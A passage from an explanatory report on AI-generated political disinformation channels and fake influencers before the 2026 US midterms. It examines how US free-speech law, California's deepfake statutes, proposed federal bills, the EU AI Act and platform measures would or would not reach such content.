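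One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640 advertising these sites on Meta's platforms, less than half the average spending on each AI ad in Wesleyan's October count. One Nation paid to find readers, whereas the blue-state YouTube channels appear to have wanted viewers who would earn them money. Popular Information does not report that AI wrote the articles.

The California Courier had spent more than $80,000 on Facebook ads since 2021 without disclosing who owned it, and appeared to have ties to conservative organisations, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026). The similarly named Courier Newsroom, on the Democratic side, planned to expand to 20 outlets before the midterms. The conservative Washington Free Beacon calls it fake news in *Dem ‘Fake News’ Op Expands to 9 More States Ahead of Midterms*, but its founder, Tara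 McGowan, discusses it publicly, so readers can find out who is behind it.

Other operators created fake influencers and reporters. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who praised Trump, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. An analyst at the security company Alethea found nine more on YouTube. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven fake reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed reports that OpenAI detected and stopped the effort, though some legitimate outlets had already published the stories.

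### A false story about a bank

American law offers few ways to act against a video that falsely claims JP Morgan has left New York for good, even though the claim is easy to check.

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most false statements simply for being false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The government can punish some lies that do specific harm, such as fraud and perjury, but a video that misleads viewers about a bank's address and earns money from ads is not obviously fraud or perjury. If its maker had bet on the bank's shares and published the story to move the price, securities law could apply.

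Under Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. JP Morgan could therefore sue the channel's owner but would find it very hard to sue YouTube. Most courts have held that this protection also covers a platform's own recommendations, but a federal appeals court ruled against TikTok on this point in 2024.

Defamation is the obvious claim against the owner, but it would be weak for this story. The bank would have to show that the statement damaged its reputation, and moving to Texas is not disgraceful. If a court treated JP Morgan as a public figure, the bank would also have to prove that the owner knew the story was false or had serious doubts about it. Mamdani's claim would also be weak, because courts don't treat exaggerations like "LOSES IT" as statements of fact. Newsom would have had a much better case over the video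 that accused his office of laundering drug money. Any of them would first have to find the owner, who may be in another country.

The story does not impersonate anyone. If its maker added a fake clip of Jamie Dimon announcing the move, Dimon could object to the use of his face and voice, but removing the clip would leave the false story intact.

### California's two election laws

In 2024 Newsom signed two laws against election deepfakes, AB 2655 and AB 2839. AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive material about candidates close to an election. AB 2839 allowed anyone who received such material to sue the person who distributed it. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies as "Mr. Reagan", the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others challenged the laws. X, Elon Musk's social network, also challenged AB 2655.

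Federal judge John Mendez ruled against the state on both laws in August 2025. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) presents the two rulings as constitutional defeats. But Mendez struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

Mendez did strike down AB 2839 on free speech grounds. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he accepted California's compelling interest in honest elections but said there were less restrictive ways to protect it. The law also required satirists to label deepfakes they published, which he considered compelled speech.

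California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom*, Cohn (2026) urged the appeals court to uphold the ruling.

The appeal would hardly affect the blue-state videos, because restoring both laws in full would not make them illegal. In the definition that HLLI quotes, AB 2839 covered media digitally created or altered so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Stock footage of a bank and William's videos of an actor at a kitchen table are both authentic records of what they show.

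### Newer rules and the actor at the table

Lawmakers kept proposing new rules. The table shows how several measures apply to one case, in which a paid actor reads an AI-written script about JP Morgan leaving New York.

| Measure | Status | What triggers it | Would it cover the actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 686 | Passed the legislature on 30 August 2026 | Deceptive audio or visual media about elections | Probably not |
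| California bill on paid creators | Proposed in August 2026 | Undisclosed payment for political content | Perhaps |
| AI Ads Act (federal) | Reintroduced in July 2026 | AI used to misrepresent a candidate or committee | No |
| Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act (federal) | Announced in July 2026 | Payment by a political committee | Only if a committee paid |
| EU AI Act | Deepfake labels required since August 2026 | Synthetic media and some AI-written text | Probably not |

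AB 686 passed its final Assembly vote 63 to 14 and was then ready to go to Newsom, according to LegiScan's *CA AB686*. It amends a section of the state's election code on deceptive recordings, so it has the same gap as AB 2839.

The bill on paid creators comes closer because it applies no matter how a video was made. California already requires creators to disclose some political payments, but enforcing this means going to court. Marc Berman's bill would let the state's campaign regulator fine creators and political committees directly, according to *Draft California bill sets penalties for influencers who keep mum* (So, 2026). The maximum fine would be $5,000, equal to the fees for 192 Virelox scripts. But campaign law mainly covers money spent to win elections, and Chan said that Virelox had no political clients. A company that pays an actor to attack Mamdani for ad revenue could argue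 that it isn't campaigning.

One of the bills that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced in July has the same gap. It would require labels on some influencers' posts when a political committee has paid for them (Tani, 2026, *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*). The bill might have covered a campaign that hired William, but not a business that did.

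Senator Adam Schiff's other bill, the AI Ads Act, would forbid using AI to misrepresent candidates or campaign committees, according to his office's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026). The newsletter WSJ Free Expression quotes the bill as covering AI use "in whole or in part", which might include a script. But William never claimed to speak for a candidate, and the video misrepresents a bank. The newsletter also objects that the bill's sponsors are Democrats from a state where AI ads had helped two unlikely Republican challengers.

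More than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. The most common kind requires a label on deepfakes. Enforcement can be slow. In July, Oregon was still investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost his congressional primary in May, had broken its law by failing to disclose AI in his campaign videos (OPB, 2026).

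California, Utah and Washington have also passed laws on provenance data, the hidden record of where a file came from, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. Accurate provenance data might even help the company behind the Virelox videos, because it would confirm that a camera filmed a real man.

The EU's definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual American one. It includes realistic synthetic pictures of objects, places and events, so an AI-generated picture of an abandoned bank tower would need a label. The labelling requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. The makers of AI tools must also add machine-readable marks to their output, but in May EU negotiators agreed to give tools already on the market until 2 December.

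The AI Act requires people who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A script read aloud probably does not count as published text. Even if it does, a company with editors could claim the exemption, and Chan said he employed editors. The act applies to businesses based in the EU wherever their viewers live, so it could cover the Dutch owners of the Alberta channels if they used AI voices or avatars. It does not cover an American company making videos for Americans.

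### Changing what pays

Weedon and colleagues set out several ways to reduce slop without recommending any of them. They suggest looking at the identity and behavior of whoever is behind a video, because the same clip can come from a fraud network or from a teenager trying out a tool.

They consider ranking and payment the most immediate ways to intervene. Their example is YouTube's restrictions on ad revenue for mass-produced videos, but there is little evidence that these worked. New York Reports began publishing months after YouTube tightened them. Without the restrictions there might have been many more such channels, but nobody outside YouTube has the figures to check.

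Ad revenue may also matter less than it seems. Weedon and colleagues describe a teenager in Burkina Faso whose fake news report of a coup in France went viral but earned him only €7. His Facebook page grew past 279,000 followers, partly because President Macron denounced the video, and he began charging about €10 an hour to teach other people how to make such videos. Facebook could not have stopped that income by cutting off his ads. Ranking changes would hurt him more, since he needed an audience to find customers. But they also let a platform suppress political speech, and a creator may never learn why the views stopped.

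The companies that make AI tools could limit bulk publishing or fully automatic posting, or charge more. A higher price would hurt someone who generates hundreds of videos from scratch, but it would barely affect Virelox, which already paid an actor $26 for each script.

### Naming the owner

If every Virelox channel had displayed the company's name, viewers could have seen that William, Omar and Julian were not independent of one another, even though few would have recognised the name. Disclosing ownership would also work whether a person or a machine wrote the script, which is its main advantage over an AI label.

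Making political channels name their owners has a serious drawback, because people have good reasons to criticise the powerful anonymously. The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, so a law that required this of every political channel would probably fail. As a private company, YouTube could impose the rule itself, perhaps only on channels that earn ad revenue, since it has to know whom it is paying. Even then, an owner could register a separate company for each channel, or put the name where few viewers would look, as the Alaska Navigator did.

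Quebec is trying a gentler, voluntary approach. Two research organisations in Montreal proposed a code of conduct for political parties that covers labels, deepfakes and misinformation, and in March 2026 the province's legislature unanimously called on its parties to follow it. A party that breaks the code faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, and the code doesn't cover businesses that aren't backed by a party.

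### Labelling more, removing faster

One problem with wider labelling is that viewers may take a label as a judgement on whether the content is true, as some experiments suggest. Weedon and colleagues also note that people overlook labels in busy feeds, platforms sometimes label real material by mistake, and creators can hide a visible watermark under their own branding. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has suggested labelling real media instead, but footage of real actors such as William could then qualify for the label.

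A label for AI-written scripts would at least apply to these channels, but YouTube can't reliably tell from a recording whether AI wrote the script. The label would also apply to a careful journalist who used a chatbot to tidy a paragraph.

Faster removal is easier to justify before an election, when a correction a week later may be useless. The Next Web points out that YouTube removed both groups of blue-state channels only after Semafor had published or asked questions. But faster removal also hurts people whose channels YouTube removes by mistake. If YouTube wrongly closes a political channel in the last week of October, a successful appeal in November comes too late for the channel to influence the vote.

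### When officials ask

Newsom's office reported accounts to YouTube throughout 2026 and took credit for more than 700 removals. People have argued bitterly about whether officials should report accounts at all since the pandemic, when platforms removed or demonetized videos over health misinformation and critics accused them of stifling free speech.

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that they lacked standing to sue, because they hadn't shown a close enough link between the officials' actions and any harm that a court order could prevent. The court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully, but the three dissenting justices thought the officials had probably violated the First Amendment. In another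 2024 case, brought by the National Rifle Association, the court unanimously confirmed that officials may persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing someone's speech.

Critics worry that a request from a powerful official always carries some pressure. In September 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed it about pandemic videos that didn't break its rules. Newsom governs the state where Google has its headquarters, and he signs or vetoes the bills that regulate it. YouTube knows this even if he makes no threats. He also signed two laws on political speech that a judge then struck down, which makes it harder to trust his office's judgment about what counts as satire.

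Officials can reasonably answer that anyone can report a video to YouTube, and that a governor whose face appears in a scam shouldn't have fewer rights than a film star. YouTube applies its own rules and can refuse a removal request. If officials couldn't report fakes of themselves, they would have to wait for a journalist to do it. Tani's report contains no sign that Newsom's staff threatened YouTube.

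The difference between these positions depends a good deal on what was in the reports. A request to remove a fake video of Newsom's face is easy to defend, but a request to remove a narrator's claim that taxes are driving out banks would be much closer to censorship, even if the claim were wrong. Newsom's office has not published a list of the accounts with the reason for each complaint. Publishing one would take little effort, let people check the office's judgment, and probably protect the office from some of the suspicion.
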